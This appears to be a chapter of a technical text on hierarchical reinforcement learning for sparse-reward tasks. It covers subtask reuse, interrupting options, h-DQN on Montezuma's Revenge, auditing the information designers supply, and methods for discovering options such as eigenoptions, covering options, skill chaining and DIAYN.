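Designers accept recursive optimality because it makes subtasks reusable. The exit rewards of −10 and −4 are correct for only one position of the goal. If the goal moves next to door A, a policy trained on them may walk to the wrong door, while a policy for leaving by the nearest door works as well as before. In the building of 100 identical rooms from the previous section, exit rewards that differed between rooms would make the rooms different learning problems, removing most of the benefit of repetition.

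Reusable subtasks also allow more of the state to be left out. In the taxi task, flat Q-learning stores 3,000 values, one for each combination of 500 states and six actions. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask uses the full state, because it keeps separate tables for each part. But the passenger's location and destination are irrelevant to Navigate, and leaving them out cuts its table from 8,000 values to 400. Similar savings elsewhere bring the total down to 632. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ-Q learned much faster than flat Q-learning with these savings. Without them, it did about as well as HAMQ, or worse.

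One way to store fewer values works only without discounting. When Get ends, the taxi is always at the passenger's starting location, wherever the taxi began. Root therefore needs only 16 values for the reward that follows Get, one for each combination of pickup location and destination, instead of 500. With a discount, the value also depends on how long Get took, which varies with the taxi's starting square. Agents trained on sparse rewards usually discount, so they can't use this shortcut.

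### Reconsidering before a subtask ends

So far the agent has always finished a subtask before choosing the next one. Sutton and colleagues showed that it can do better by interrupting subtasks. At every step, the agent compares the value of continuing with option o, Q(s, o), to the value of choosing again, V(s). If continuing is worth less, it stops and chooses again.

The reasoning is short. Interrupting once and then behaving as before gains V(s) − Q(s, o), which is positive whenever the rule applies. The same comparison holds at every later step, so the interrupting agent never does worse than the committed one. It needs no retraining, and the options themselves stay the same. (Methods that learn when to terminate, covered later, change the options.)

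This guarantee assumes correct values, which a hierarchical agent may not have where it needs them. Its higher levels ordinarily learn only in states where a subtask can start or end. Dietterich notes that an agent that may switch at any time needs values in every state at every level, which takes more exploration, computation and memory. If those estimates are poor, the agent may interrupt a good option for a gain that doesn't exist.

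### Four returns from one gridworld

Reconsidering at deployment can't fix everything, because the manager may have learned a policy that is wrong for an agent that reconsiders. The semi-Markov paper, a preprint from October 2026, uses a small example to separate the two losses.

An agent walks around an obstacle to a goal and receives a reward of −1 per step. The manager picks subgoals exactly five steps away, so it has two choices at any point. The left route takes 12 steps and the right route takes 14. Each route has one cell where the agent has a 50% chance of jumping ahead. On the left, the jump saves two steps. On the right, the cell is one step from the start, and the jump ends five steps from the goal.

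| | Agent finishes each subgoal | Agent chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Manager trained to finish each subgoal | −12 | −11 |
| Manager trained to choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

The manager trained to finish each subgoal goes left. If the jump happens, the agent lands one cell past its subgoal and has to walk back, which cancels the gain, so the trip takes 12 steps whether or not the jump happens. If the same manager can choose again after the jump, the agent keeps going and needs only 10 steps, which lowers the average to 11.

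The manager trained to choose again sends the agent right and onto the jump cell. If nothing happens, the agent steps off and back on, so each retry takes two steps. The jump fails once on average, so the average total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps. This policy does badly if the agent has to finish each subgoal, because the first subgoal is partway along the right-hand corridor and an agent that has jumped to the far end has to walk back to it. The agent then needs 14 steps whether or not it jumps.

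The full gap between −12 and −8 therefore has two parts. One step is execution suboptimality, the loss from not reconsidering. The other three are policy suboptimality, the loss from training the manager for an agent that doesn't reconsider. According to the preprint, Sutton and colleagues identified the first loss but overlooked the second.

The same ordering (−8, −11, −12, −14, from best to worst) holds for any two-level hierarchy in an MDP, although some of the returns may be equal. The proof keeps the worker fixed and assumes that each manager is optimal for the way it was trained, so it doesn't cover a half-trained manager.

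### When reconsidering makes things worse

With more than two levels, the guarantee that reconsidering helps also requires that every subtask or action a lower level can choose be directly available to the top level. The preprint calls this extra condition task-subtree compatibility.

The paper gives a counterexample in which this condition fails. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the top level has called a middle-level task, which is running subtask X, and continuing with X is worth −5 to the top level. If all decisions restart, the middle level switches to subtask Y, which scores better on the middle level's own reward but is worth only −8 to the top level. The top level can't call X itself, so if its other choices are all worse than −5, restarting loses value. If it could call X, it would always have a choice at least as good as continuing.

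The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Dietterich's taxi hierarchy violates it, because Root can call Get and Put but not Navigate. But Dietterich reports that choosing again at every step, which he calls non-hierarchical execution, still improved results in his experiments.

### Deployment tests

The preprint tested reconsideration on hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), a goal-conditioned method that a later section covers. The agents trained in the usual way, finishing each subgoal, and only their behaviour at deployment changed. The table gives success rates over 10 seeds, with standard deviations:

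| Task | Finishes each subgoal | Chooses again at every step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntReacher with random transitions | 49.1% ± 5.9 | 72.1% ± 2.9 | 23.0 |
| UR5 (robot arm) | 73.1% ± 4.4 | 76.3% ± 4.1 | 3.2 |
| AntReacher | 91.7% ± 1.4 | 94.0% ± 1.1 | 2.3 |
| AntFourrooms | 69.1% ± 5.7 | 71.3% ± 6.0 | 2.2 |

The large gain comes from the task with added randomness, which fits the theory. When the agent is repeatedly moved at random, a subgoal that made sense a few steps ago may no longer do so. The smaller gains are less certain. For AntFourrooms, if the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, which is more than the gain itself. Interruption requires no extra training, so it is worth trying on any trained two-level agent, but these results suggest a large improvement only where the environment is unpredictable.

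The preprint reports the second loss for option-critic agents in a four-room grid. In one version, each move had a one-in-three chance of being replaced by a move to a random neighbouring cell. With eight options, committed agents needed 28.9 steps on average to reach the goal. Choosing again at every step reduced this to 23.4, and training the manager for that behaviour reduced it to 16.8. When the random move could instead end in any free cell in the grid, the averages were 131.3, 104.8 and 69.1 steps.

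Both changes lowered the average number of steps in all twelve settings, and the change in training lowered it more than the change in deployment in ten of them. However, the new training method also changed the options' exit rewards and how they learned to terminate, so the gain isn't due to the manager alone. Results also varied widely in some settings. In one with four options, the agents trained with commitment averaged 41.8 steps when they could choose again, with a standard deviation of 35.1.

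The agents in these tests still finished their options while collecting training data. Only the manager's learning target assumed a new choice at every step:

V(s, o) ← r + γ max V(s′, o′)

Agents that actually switched at every step from the start of training did worse in the two settings with learning curves in the paper's main text. Constant switching cuts options short before they take the agent anywhere new, and it leaves each option with fragments of experience partly produced by other options. In a sparse-reward task, the agent therefore has good reason to commit to each option while it explores, even if it will reconsider at every step once trained.

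## Writing the subgoals by hand, and counting what the designer supplied

Dietterich wrote the taxi's subtasks himself, and the agent only had to learn how to carry them out. Writing subtasks by hand is the most direct way to get a hierarchy, and it can make an otherwise hopeless sparse-reward task learnable. But the designer then supplies part of the solution, and the agent's score doesn't measure how large that part is.

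### h-DQN on Montezuma's Revenge

In the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb down ladders, avoid a deadly skull, pick up a key and carry it to a door. The key earns 100 points and opening the door earns 300. The player earns nothing before reaching the key, which *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) puts about 70 primitive decisions away. DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network that takes the screen as input, scores 0. A large-scale version called Gorila averages 4.16.

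Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a manager to DQN and called the result h-DQN. It works as follows:

1. A custom-built object detector finds candidate subgoals on the screen. The paper's plots name six: the key, two doors and three ladders.
2. The manager, a DQN that reads the last four screens, picks one of these objects.
3. The worker, a second DQN, receives the same four screens plus an image that marks where the chosen object is, and picks the joystick moves.
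4. An internal critic compares the positions of the player and the object. It pays the worker 1 if the player has reached the object and 0 otherwise.
5. When the player reaches the object or dies, the manager's buffer receives one transition with all the points earned since the last choice.

For the first 2.3 million or so training steps, the manager picks subgoals at random while the worker practises reaching them. Both levels then train together for another 2 million steps. Kulkarni and colleagues adjust the worker's exploration separately for each subgoal. In the conference version, they cut the share of random actions to 10% once the worker reaches that subgoal more than 90% of the time.

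By the end of training, the agent earned around 400 points per episode, the value of the key plus the door. The worker learned the easier subgoals first, such as the middle ladder and the right-hand door, and the manager gradually chose the key and the bottom ladders more often.

The subgoals greatly shrink the search. With 18 joystick actions, there are 18⁷⁰, or about 10⁸⁸, sequences of 70 decisions. In the paper's sample run, the manager got through the door with three choices (bottom-right ladder, key, top-right door), and there are only 6³ = 216 ways to make three choices from six objects. The 10⁸⁸ figure exaggerates the difficulty, because many of those sequences reach the key, and the 216 figure leaves out the worker's millions of practice steps. But the worker can learn from that practice only because reaching a nearby ladder already earns it a reward of 1.

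### What the designers supplied

- A detector that turns pixels into objects. Kulkarni and colleagues note that learning to do this without supervision was an open problem.
- A short list of objects worth considering.
- The relation that counts as success, "the player reaches the object". They suggest others for other games, such as a bullet reaching an asteroid.
- The player's position, which the critic needs.
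- A test for whether the player has arrived.
- The subgoal's location, drawn directly onto the worker's input.
- The rule that a subgoal lasts until success or death. They list the inability to interrupt a subgoal as one obstacle to solving the whole game.
- A training schedule that lets the worker practise before the manager learns.
- A discount that applies once per subgoal instead of once per step, as in HIRO.

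The agent still had to learn how to move, which objects to pursue and in what order. The order matters because the critic rewards the worker for reaching a door whether or not the player has the key. None of the systems the paper compared it with received the objects or the rewards for reaching them, so the gap between 400 and 0 reflects the combined effect of the hierarchy and this information.

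### Later scores on the same game

A 2017 survey, *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing*, reports 3,500 points for an agent guided by written instructions. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports 43,791 for a method called Go-Explore, against 4,753 for an average human. This version has no manager. It keeps an archive of the situations it has visited, restores the simulator to one of them, explores from there with random actions and adds anything new to the archive. It decides what is new by shrinking each frame to a tiny image and grouping those that look alike. A policy then learns from the best trajectories.

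They also tried grouping situations by facts about the game: the player's coordinates, the room, the level and the keys. The mean score rose to 1,731,645, about 40 times higher and above the human record of 1.2 million. This is a cleaner measure of what game knowledge is worth than the h-DQN result, because the algorithm stayed largely the same. (The coordinates also made possible a better rule for choosing where to explore next, which contributed to the gain.)

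More recent search methods have recovered some of that gain without the coordinates. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of the game in parallel with random actions. When the player dies in one copy, that copy restarts from the most promising surviving one. They report a mean score of 196,312 and a best run of 263,111. On *Pitfall!*, another hard Atari game, their mean of 101,972 nearly equals the 102,571 that Go-Explore achieved with coordinates.

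Mhammedi and Cohan say their method doesn't rely on domain-specific knowledge, but it does include design choices. It restores saved simulator states and treats a lost life as failure. On *Montezuma's Revenge* they also defined an extra failure state by hand to stop the method from exploiting a bug, and on *Pitfall!* they turned off the game's timer during exploration.

Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns its own options from experience without being given subgoals. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it outperformed the two flat agents and one model-learning agent they compared it with. These later methods all had far more data than h-DQN's roughly 4.3 million steps, so the scores can't be used to rank the algorithms.

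### Coordinates, intervals and thresholds

A designer who never lists subgoals can still supply a lot of information by choosing the subgoal space. Suppose the subgoals for the ant are x,y coordinates, with each coordinate divided into ten ranges, so the manager has 100 subgoals to choose from. If the subgoals also included the ant's eight joint angles, divided in the same way, there would be ten billion. By leaving the angles out, the designer has decided that only position matters, which is true in a maze but would be wrong for a task that required a particular posture.

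Coordinates can also take work to obtain. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, obtained them using hand-coded classifiers that located the player on the screen and knowledge of the game's map. The agent's final policy plays from pixels alone, so watching it play doesn't reveal this help.

The subgoal interval, c, also carries information about the task, because the best choice depends on how long the useful parts of the task last, much as the spacing of the lights did for the combination lock. A designer who tries several intervals and keeps the best learns this from the task, and those trials also use experience.

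The success threshold is the distance within which a subgoal counts as reached. If the threshold is a straight-line distance of 2 units and the maze wall is 1 unit thick, the worker can collect its reward for a subgoal behind the wall without finding the way round. With a threshold of 0.1 units, a worker that can barely walk may never collect a reward.

### Subgoals written by a language model

Recent systems use language models for much of this writing. *MaestroMotif* (2024) does this for the dungeon game NetHack. A language model writes Python code that determines when each skill may start and when it ends. It also writes the manager, a function that returns the index of the next skill. When a user describes a new task in words, the model writes a new manager that combines the trained skills without further training. The model also writes and runs unit tests, and uses the results to improve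 the manager's code. The human still supplies the task description and decides which parts of the game's state the code can read.

In *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026), a vision-language model identifies the current subgoal at every step, and a language model generates a reward to match it. On gridworld tasks with keys and doors, an agent trained this way learned faster and more reliably than one trained on the sparse reward alone. It also beat RUDDER and LaRe, two methods that spread an episode's final reward over its individual steps. Neither method uses the subgoals, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of the hierarchy from the benefit of a model that already associates keys with doors.

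In *Select-to-Act* (2026), a language-guided agent learns a dense reward model from the rewards the environment gives for finished subtasks. The model's predictions supplement the worker's reward at each step, and their estimated totals over longer segments train the manager. An error in the reward model can therefore mislead both levels. Rare rewards also make such a model hard to judge by its average error. If one transition in 1,000 gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, a model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of only 0.001.

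An agent can also write its own subgoals. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), each subgoal is a short text, and the agent chooses at every turn whether to keep or replace the current one. The designer's contribution here includes any fixed bonuses added to the task's reward.

A generated function that runs without errors but rewards the wrong situation is harder to spot than one that crashes or fails a test, especially if the test came from the same model and contains the same mistake. In a key-and-door task, for example, the generated code might set "go to the door" as the current subgoal before the agent has the key. The worker's success rate would rise as it learned to reach the door, while the agent's success rate on the task stayed at zero. This pattern is a useful warning sign, but it also appears early in training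 when the subgoals are fine and the manager hasn't yet learned their order.

A more direct check is to label saved frames by hand. Suppose a success test makes no mistakes on 300 frames in which the subgoal has not been reached. Its true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). If errors at that rate were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 steps. Training makes this worse, because the worker is rewarded for finding states where the test is wrong.

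### The case for and against handwritten subgoals

Handwritten subgoals are easy to read and check. Klissarov and colleagues point out that people can follow a robot's decisions more easily as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" than as forces on its joints, and can correct the robot in the same terms. A designer can also test the critic on saved screens before training and then track each subgoal separately. The h-DQN plots do this for the key, so they would show whether a low score came from a manager that rarely chose the key or a worker that couldn't reach it. If a system only has to do one job, there is little reason to make the agent discover subgoals that an engineer can write down in an afternoon.

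Lintunen and Machado object that an agent should discover its subgoals rather than be given them, and that a method that relies on given subgoals is only as general as those subgoals. This objection is decisive if the research question is how agents find structure, but much less important if the aim is a working robot. In either case, a reader may credit the algorithm with information that came from the designer.

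Handwritten subgoals can also be wrong, and the worker will still pursue them. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a poorly matched hierarchy can slow learning, citing experiments by Jong and colleagues (2008) in which such a hierarchy led to very bad exploration.

### Auditing the designer's contribution

An audit starts with a written list of every fact the designer supplied, like the one above for h-DQN. A flat agent then gets the same facts as observations or bonuses:

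| Supplied to h-DQN | Equivalent for a flat agent |
|---|---|
| Object locations | Extra images marking the six objects |
| Reward for reaching the chosen object | A bonus the first time it reaches each object in an episode, with flags showing which bonuses it has collected |
| Practice before the manager learns | The same number of steps with bonuses alone |
| One discount per subgoal | A per-step discount closer to 1, such as 0.9999 |

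Each bonus should be given only once per episode, so that the agent can't collect it repeatedly. If a ladder gave a bonus of 1 on every visit and the agent could return every 20 steps, the future visits would be worth about 4.5 at γ = 0.99. Many Atari agents cap each reward at 1, so going back and forth to the ladder would be worth more than opening the door. Both agents' final scores should include only the task's own reward.

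If the flat agent does as well as the hierarchical one, the facts the designer supplied were enough on their own. This happened in Molinghen and Lenaerts's laser gridworld, where a method without subgoals learned well once crossing a laser earned a reward. The h-DQN paper doesn't report this comparison, so we don't know how much its manager contributed.

Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. They gave Go-Explore a handmade description of the situation, and gave the same description to an agent that had no archive and earned bonuses for reaching rarely visited situations. The second agent found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. The handmade description therefore can't explain Go-Explore's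 success by itself. The ability to restore saved simulator states also counts as something the designer supplied, and this comparison doesn't measure its effect separately.

In *TopoExplore* (2026), an audit changed the explanation of a result. The method extends Go-Explore with a signal based on the topology of the explored area and with cues about doors and keys. The paper traces its gain on *Montezuma's Revenge* to the cues and says that its logs don't show that the topological signal caused it. It also says that testing Go-Explore with the same cues but no topological signal would settle the question, and that nobody has done this.

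Wayfarer has no handwritten subgoals to give the comparison agent, so Lintunen and Machado could test its options by removing them. On ten hard Atari games, the full agent scored between 1.21 and 2.51 times as much as the version without options, depending on how they averaged the games.

The audit should also include tuning. If the designer tried all 15 combinations of five intervals and three thresholds before choosing the best, the flat agent should also get 15 tuning runs.

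## Discovering subgoals and options from the structure of the environment

An agent without a handwritten list of subgoals can look for them in how the states of its environment connect. Most methods for this treat the environment as a graph, with states as nodes and an edge between two states if a single action takes the agent from one to the other. The graph has the same doorways, dead ends and distant corners whether or not the agent has ever received a reward, so these methods appeal to people working on sparse-reward tasks. Some of them still need the agent to have reached the goal at least once, which matters a lot when choosing between them.

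### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a state that connects two large regions, such as a doorway between rooms. Once a method has found the bottlenecks, the agent trains one option for each, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. Methods differ in how they find the bottlenecks.

McGovern and Barto (2001) look for what several successful runs have in common, using a score called diverse density. The agent sorts its past runs into successes and failures and computes, for each state s,

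DD(s) = ∏ P(s ∈ τ⁺) × ∏ (1 − P(s ∈ τ⁻))

The first product runs over the successful runs τ⁺ and the second over the failed runs τ⁻. When there are few states, P can be the share of a run's steps that the agent spent in s. The score assumes all successful runs pass through the same place. If a room has two doors and one successful run uses the left door while another uses the right, both doors score zero. States next to the goal can outscore the doorway because only successful runs get that far, so the designer has to exclude those states.

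Graph-cut methods find the weakest connection between two regions. Q-Cut (2002) treats transition probabilities as edge capacities and finds the set of edges with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates the start from the goal. This requires a graph of the whole environment. *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2004) avoids that by cutting small graphs built from the agent's most recent experience.

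Betweenness measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states:

b(v) = Σ w(s, t) · σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t)

Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w is a weight for each pair. Suppose a single doorway cell joins two rooms of 20 cells each. The other 40 cells form 780 pairs, and the doorway is on every shortest path for the 400 pairs that have one cell in each room. The measure also works without doorways. In Tic-Tac-Toe, Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, found that it identifies setting up a fork as a useful skill. But according to *Hyperbolic Embeddings for Learning Options in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the time needed to compute it grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of edges, so a grid with a million cells and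 about two million edges needs on the order of two trillion operations.

Doorway options can also make exploration worse. In *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) gave a randomly acting agent in a four-room grid four options, each leading from anywhere in one room to the nearest doorway. These options increased diffusion time, the expected number of decisions needed to get from one randomly chosen state to another. The agent kept going back to the doorways and rarely got far into a room. If it chooses uniformly among four single moves and one doorway option, its chance of making 20 single moves in a row is only about 1% (0.8²⁰).

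They then had agents learn to reach goals in different parts of the grid over 250 episodes of 100 steps each, repeated 100 times. Doorway options were competitive when the goal was near a doorway but fell behind when it was far from one. Sutton and colleagues had found much the same with their hand-designed hallway options.

Research on bottlenecks has slowed. The newest method that Klissarov and colleagues describe is Evans and Şimşek's from 2023, which uses a clustering measure called modularity to build hierarchies with several levels.

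### Eigenoptions on a path of four states

Machado and colleagues proposed eigenoptions as an alternative to options based on bottlenecks. Eigenoptions lead the agent along the main directions in which the environment extends, whether or not it has bottlenecks.

Suppose there are four states in a row, numbered 1 to 4, and the agent can step left or right. The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A. D has each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal, and A has a 1 for every pair of neighbours:

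```
      1  −1   0   0
L =  −1   2  −1   0
      0  −1   2  −1
      0   0  −1   1
```

An eigenvector e of L satisfies Le = λe for some number λ, its eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector has the same entry for every state, so it contains no information about direction. The second-smallest is 2 − √2, about 0.586, with the eigenvector

e ≈ (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65)

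The first row of L confirms this, since 0.65 − 0.27 = 0.38 ≈ 0.586 × 0.65. For an eigenvector of length 1, the eigenvalue equals the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring entries (0.383² + 0.541² + 0.383² ≈ 0.586). A small eigenvalue therefore means the entries change gradually from state to state. This eigenvector changes as gradually as possible without being constant, which is why it orders the states from one end of the path to the other.

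The option's reward for moving from s to s′ is the difference between the two entries:

r(s, s′) = e[s′] − e[s]

An agent that starts in state 4 and walks left receives rewards of 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38. Steps to the right give the same amounts with a negative sign, so a round trip adds up to zero before discounting and the agent gains nothing by walking back and forth. It also has an extra action, terminate, which is worth 0. In state 1 the only available step gives −0.38, so the agent terminates there. The option therefore takes the agent to the left end.

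If e is an eigenvector, so is −e. Flipping the signs makes the reward for every step to the right positive, and the resulting option ends in state 4. The agent now has an option for each end of the path, and it learned both from a reward it received at every step, without any reward from the task.

The next eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). One of its options goes to the nearer end of the path and the other goes from either end to the middle. These trips are shorter, and in general larger eigenvalues give options that act over shorter distances. (Machado and colleagues use a normalised Laplacian in their experiments. It changes the numbers in this example, but the first two options still run to the two ends.)

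### How many eigenoptions are enough

Machado and colleagues tested the idea in an open 10-by-10 grid, an I-shaped maze and a four-room grid. The agent started in one corner and received a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite one. While learning, it chose at random among single moves and options. It used this experience to learn a policy that contained only single moves, so the options could help only with exploration. Each result was an average of 100 trials.

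Using only a few eigenoptions hurt performance, and the best results came with 64. In the four-room grid, the first options mostly led to particular rooms, and only the fifth ended at a doorway. With few options, the agent spent its time travelling between a handful of distant places. Adding shorter options let it explore the space in between. But 64 is a lot for a grid with 100 cells, and the agent had the full graph of the environment from the beginning.

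No run with 64 options that led to randomly chosen states did as well as runs with the eigenoptions, so having many options wasn't enough by itself.

For environments with too many states to list, Machado and colleagues sampled transitions, recording the change in the agent's observation at each new one. They then applied a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a table of data. When there are few states and every transition is recorded once, this recovers the eigenvectors of L. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, some of the resulting options led the agent to stairs, ropes and doors, much like the subgoals that Kulkarni and colleagues had supplied by hand. The process was not fully autonomous, because the researchers chose six starting positions for each game and inspected all 1,024 options afterwards. They also used the game's emulator to look one step ahead when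 running the options.

Later methods train neural networks to approximate the eigenvectors, as in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023). The main difficulty is that the training objectives usually assume samples from the whole state space, which an agent that needs help with exploration doesn't have. Current methods therefore alternate between finding options in the region the agent has covered and using those options to explore further.

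This family has the most recent progress. Klissarov and colleagues report that Theophilou and Şimşek (2025) added counts of the agent's visits to each state. The resulting options improved exploration in small environments and worked better with one-way transitions, such as a ledge the agent can jump off but not climb. Two papers from 2026 apply Laplacian-based options to continuous control.

### Covering options

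Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, chose options to reduce one particular number. The cover time is the expected number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state. It matters for sparse rewards because an agent that has visited every state has also found the goal. For a graph with n states, the expected cover time is at most about

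n² ln n / λ₂

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian. A larger λ₂ gives a lower bound, so the algorithm tries to increase it:

1. Compute the eigenvector that belongs to λ₂.
2. Find the states with its largest and smallest entries, and create two options, one in each direction between them.
3. Add the new link to the graph and repeat until there are enough options.

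On a path of four states, the algorithm adds an option linking states 1 and 4, which turns the path into a ring. If the option counts as one step, the expected cover time from the worst starting state falls from 11 steps to 6. But the option takes three moves, and if each move counts, the cover time falls only to about 9.7. By the same count, the cover time from state 1 rises from 9 to about 9.7.

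The guarantee does not apply to the ring. The ring's second- and third-smallest eigenvalues are equal, so no single extra link can increase λ₂. Adding links can also make the true cover time worse, even when the bound improves.

In a four-room grid, Jinnai and colleagues measured the following with eight options:

| Options | λ₂ | Expected cover time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 1,094.8 |
| Eigenoptions | 0.054 | 695.9 |
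| Covering options | 0.065 | 672.0 |

Both kinds of option reduced the cover time by more than a third, with only a small difference between them. To simplify the comparison, the experimenters restricted each eigenoption to a single starting state, whereas the original version can start almost anywhere. The table also appears to count each option as one step, so the reduction in actual moves is probably smaller.

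In a more realistic test, the agent found its options while learning a large maze. It added four every 10,000 steps, up to 32, and trained them on the experience it had already collected. Agents with these options reliably found the goal, while the agent with only single moves never did. The results for this maze omit betweenness options because generating them took more than 20 minutes.

The method assumes that every transition can be reversed and that the agent has, or can learn, the graph. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) relaxes the second assumption. The successor representation records how often the agent can expect to visit each state from every other state, with later visits discounted. The agent can learn it step by step, much as it learns Q-values, and its eigenvectors can replace those of the Laplacian. The successor representation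 still provides only two covering options at a time, and the agent has to update it before computing the next two.

### Skill chaining

Skill chaining works backwards from the goal. Konidaris and Barto (2009), in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, build a sequence of options in which each one ends where the next can start:

1. Train an option whose subgoal is the task's goal.
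2. Record the states from which it succeeds within a time limit and those from which it fails, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The states classified as successes form the option's initiation set.
3. Train a new option whose subgoal is to enter that initiation set.
4. Repeat until an initiation set includes the state in which the task starts.

Every option in the finished chain is on a route to the goal, so the agent doesn't waste effort on unrelated parts of the environment. But it has to reach the goal before it can train the first option. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, lists this and the need for an explicit goal state as the method's main limitations.

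Long chains also need very reliable options. If each option succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of five succeeds 59% of the time and a chain of ten only 35%. A low estimate of success may only reflect a lack of data about a state, so later versions track this uncertainty. They let the agent try an option from states where it might work, but aim a new option only at states from which the existing one is known to work.

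*Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining* (Bagaria and Konidaris, 2020) used neural networks to extend skill chaining to high-dimensional, continuous tasks. A later version added a learned model of how actions change the state. On four sparse-reward tasks in a physics simulator, it needed at least 100 times less experience than a flat agent without a model, and at least five times less than deep skill chaining. A flat agent with a model solved none of the tasks, so the gain can't come from the model alone.

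Deep skill graphs address the dependence on a first success. In *Skill Discovery for Exploration and Planning using Deep Skill Graphs*, Bagaria, Senthil and Konidaris (2021) let the agent choose its own target regions, connect them with chains of skills, and extend the resulting graph into unexplored areas. When the agent receives a goal, it plans a route through the graph to a point near the goal and learns only the remaining stretch. The latest skill-chaining work that Klissarov and colleagues cite, from 2025, continues this approach.

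### Skills trained to be distinguishable

Diversity-based methods don't build a graph at all. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the best-known one, DIAYN. Before each episode, the agent draws a skill number z at random and follows the policy π(a | s, z) until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is

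r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing that skill. With 50 equally likely skills, the reward is 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance and ln 50, about 3.9, when it is certain. Each skill thus learns to visit states that the other skills avoid, which makes the discriminator's task easier.

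The formula doesn't require the skills to be useful. Fifty skills in which the ant stands still in different postures could earn the full 3.9 at every step, just as 50 skills that take it to different places could. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishable skills need not differ in a meaningful way. They therefore also reward random action, so that a skill has to stay well away from the others to remain recognisable. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, but none of its skills took it in a straight line.

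In the sparse-reward test, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order, with a reward only at each waypoint. A manager chose among the trained skills and kept each choice for 100 steps. It outperformed two flat agents and an agent with exploration bonuses, though the paper presents the scores only as curves. Results improved further when the discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass as input, because the skills then had to differ in where the ant went. The designer supplies information by imposing that restriction, just as by choosing x,y coordinates as a subgoal space.

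Later methods try to build this preference for movement into the objective. DADS, from 2020, rewards skills whose effects are both varied and predictable, which makes them easier to combine in a plan. Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, from 2022, favours large changes of state because DIAYN's objective gives no incentive to go further once skills are distinguishable. The latest advance that Klissarov and colleagues describe, from 2024, measures the difference between skills with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart their outcomes are.

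### When the structure doesn't fit the task

The common objection to these methods is that an agent that ignores the task may find structure the task doesn't need. Suppose a building has 100 rooms in a 10-by-10 grid, with a doorway between every pair of neighbouring rooms. The building has 180 doorways, and a shortest route between opposite corners passes through 18 of them. The other 162 are also bottlenecks, but options that lead to them don't help on that route.

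Useless options also make an agent choose useful actions less often. An agent that chooses uniformly among four moves and 64 options picks a single move in only 6% of its decisions. A manager can learn to avoid the useless options only after it has reached the goal.

The usual justification for the effort of discovering options is that the same structure can serve many tasks. Machado and colleagues used one set of 64 eigenoptions for several pairs of start and goal positions in the four-room grid, and agents with options learned faster than agents without them in almost every case. Deep skill graphs also rely on reuse, since the agent explores once and can then plan towards each new goal. There need to be enough tasks to justify the effort of discovery, and they need to share most of their transitions, because moving a wall can change the best options even if the goal stays in the same place.

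The objection is much stronger for a single task with one distant reward. Discovery can still help if it gets the agent to the goal for the first time, as covering options did in the large maze. In that case, the benefit comes from exploration, and a flat agent with a good exploration bonus might do just as well.

Some recent work also uses rewards to find structure. Klissarov and colleagues describe options that Tse and colleagues (2025) derived from a "default representation", which depends on rewards as well as transitions. These options explore differently around regions with negative rewards. Tse and Machado (2026) later proposed a way to learn this representation's main eigenvector with a neural network. This approach could help a robot avoid hazards on the way to an unknown goal, but it can't guide the robot towards a reward it has never seen.

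### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on whether the agent can already reach the goal. If it sometimes does, or if someone can demonstrate the task, skill chaining is a good default because it concentrates options along the route to the goal. Otherwise the agent needs options that help it explore, and it can switch to skill chaining after its first success. Klissarov and colleagues also suggest combining the two kinds of option.

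If there are few enough states to list, covering options are a sensible choice when the agent can use only a handful of options. Eigenoptions make more sense when the agent will face many tasks and can use dozens of options. Bottleneck options suit environments with obvious doorways and goals close to them, but the agent should also have other ways to explore.

When the agent observes images or a robot's full state, the realistic candidates are neural Laplacian options and diversity-based skills. Laplacian options are better for covering distance, as long as the agent can gradually extend the region it samples from. Diversity-based skills are more useful when the agent first has to learn to control its body. If location matters, the designer should either give the discriminator only the agent's position or use one of the later methods that favour large movements.

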